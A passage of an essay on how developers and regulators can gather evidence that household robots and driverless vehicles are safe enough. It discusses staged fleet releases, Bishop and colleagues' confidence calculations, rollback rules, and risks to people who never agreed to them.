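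The manufacturer can learn only slowly how often its updates make things worse. If 20 updates have all gone well, the rate of bad ones could still be as high as 14%. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version and operating conditions with every decision of a driving monitor. With similar records from a robot, an assessor could set aside the hours that an update had made irrelevant and keep the rest.

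### Releasing robots in stages

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a "cyclic dependency" in gathering evidence from real use: developers can resolve the uncertainty about safety only by putting vehicles on the road, but that uncertainty is a reason to keep them off it. They propose that developers release a vehicle once testing and sound engineering support a reasonable, though uncertain, expectation that it is safe enough, and then use data from operation to reduce the uncertainty quickly. They insist that this does not excuse releasing an unfinished product and correcting it later.

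The proposal depends on learning from near misses. If a robot had 50 near misses for every serious injury, 60,000 hours without a near miss would be as informative as 3 million without an injury, and the fleet of 10,000 would log those hours in a day and a half. But this calculation requires knowing the ratio, which may change with the task. Some near misses may also go unnoticed, such as when a robot almost mixes two cleaning products. Koopman and Wagner also rely on the developer having a strong safety culture, which is hard for an outsider to verify.

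Staged release limits how many people are exposed while evidence is gathered, and aviation offers a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might include only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by 2014. The tests cannot justify confidence in a whole lifetime of flying, but they can support confidence in a small fleet's first six months, which then help to support confidence in the next six months with more aircraft.

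Bishop and colleagues work out how fast such a fleet can grow. Starting from a record with no mishaps, they calculate how much further operation will probably also be free of them. The assessor supplies one number, the initial confidence that the design contains no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, they assume the failure rate that makes the prediction most pessimistic.

Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence, and picture 1,000 fleets in this position, of which 900 have no fault and 100 do:

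- In the worst case, each faulty fleet has a 69% chance of completing its first month without a mishap. (A more dangerous fault would probably have revealed itself, and a milder one would do less harm later.) That leaves 969 clean fleets.
- The fleets then operate for another five months. All 900 sound fleets stay clean, along with about 11 of the faulty ones.
- A fleet with one clean month therefore has a 911 in 969 chance, or 94%, of five more.

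The next table shows how much initial confidence the assessor needs for different amounts of future operation.

| Future operation, compared with past | To be 90% sure of no mishap | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as much | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |

With 80% initial confidence and a 10% tolerance for a mishap in the next stage, a developer can operate for three times the total so far. One test vehicle running for a month without a mishap allows three in the second month, and nine in the third is within the limit. If the fleet then stops growing, its 13 mishap-free vehicle-months allow another 39, which nine vehicles will use up in about 4.3 months.

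A growing fleet uses up its allowance of future operation faster. In the example with five times as much future operation, a year in which vehicles enter service at a steady rate justifies only about another 1.45 calendar years, because more vehicles are on the road in the later months. Bishop and colleagues also model a small industrial fleet that runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which they have 95% confidence drops to 10 months when production starts. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

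With 80% initial confidence, there may be a 20% chance that the robot has a fault that will eventually hurt someone. Staging does not make a faulty design safe, but it makes it more likely that only nine robots, rather than 10,000, have the fault when someone is hurt.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes neither the machine nor its use changes, and that a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up, with no way to calculate a recovery. They recommend it for machines with limited jobs in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, and for the first months of a car meant for public roads. The method could cover the tote-carrying humanoid in a fenced warehouse for its whole working life. For household robots it would stop being usable early, because even if the design met a target of one serious injury per million hours, 10,000 robots would cause about one a month.

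A household developer therefore also needs rules for restricting the robot's tasks or reverting its software, written before release, when nobody is under pressure to explain away an accident. The rules could require suspending a chore in every home after a serious injury during that chore, and returning cooking to human supervision after two dropped pans in a month. A new software version could run in 100 homes while the other 9,900 keep the old one, so that the developer can compare the two over the same weeks and can return to the old version. HORIBA MIRA treats monitoring, response and change as separate phases of regulation after approval, so that the regulator stays involved once the vehicle is in service.

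### Staged releases in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's freeway service in California is a good recent example of expansion and retreat. The retreat in November 2026 worked because Waymo could remove freeways from the ODD without closing the rest of the service. Its return to freeways in June, after a software update, is less reassuring, because its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.

Robot releases have been harder to judge. GXO's plan for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years at least depends on successful trials. Xinhua reports that China's industry ministry and state assets regulator began a programme in June 2026 that aims for regular deployment of humanoids in representative settings by the end of the year, and for the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000. Those goals set a date and a quantity, but a staged release in Bishop and colleagues' sense would make the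 quantity depend on the record so far.

1X's NEO has a different first stage, in which a remote operator guides the robot, according to Компьютерра. That is a reasonable way to learn whether the motors, hands and balance are safe around people. But when the company replaces the operator's decisions with a neural network's, the software change will be about as large as possible, and the earlier hours will be poor evidence about the network's decisions.

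### People who have not agreed to the risk

An early home robot also puts people other than its owner at risk, such as a visiting grandchild, a cleaner, or the family upstairs if it starts a fire. These people get few of the benefits and, unlike the owner, cannot read the warnings, weigh the risk against a cleaner house, or send the robot back. Koopman includes this transfer of risk among the reasons why a good overall injury rate may not be acceptable.

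A public agency decides whether Waymo may use California's roads, and it can withdraw permission on behalf of pedestrians, who have not individually agreed to driverless taxis. A household robot enters a private home because somebody bought it. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) ranks who decides what is safe enough, and on what data, as the leading ethical issue in deployment. If the manufacturer and the buyer make that decision for a household robot, nobody in the process represents a grandchild in the home, who has not agreed to the robot either.

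Keeping robots out of homes with small children during the first stage is a sensible precaution, but it means that stage provides almost no evidence about small children, who will visit some of the homes anyway and live in many more once sales widen. Before then, the developer can run tests with child-sized dummies and start with a few homes with small children, where the parents have agreed and an adult with a stop button is in the room. The hours from those homes should have their own injury limit, because averaging them with a much larger number of hours in childless homes would hide the risk to the children, who had no say in taking it.
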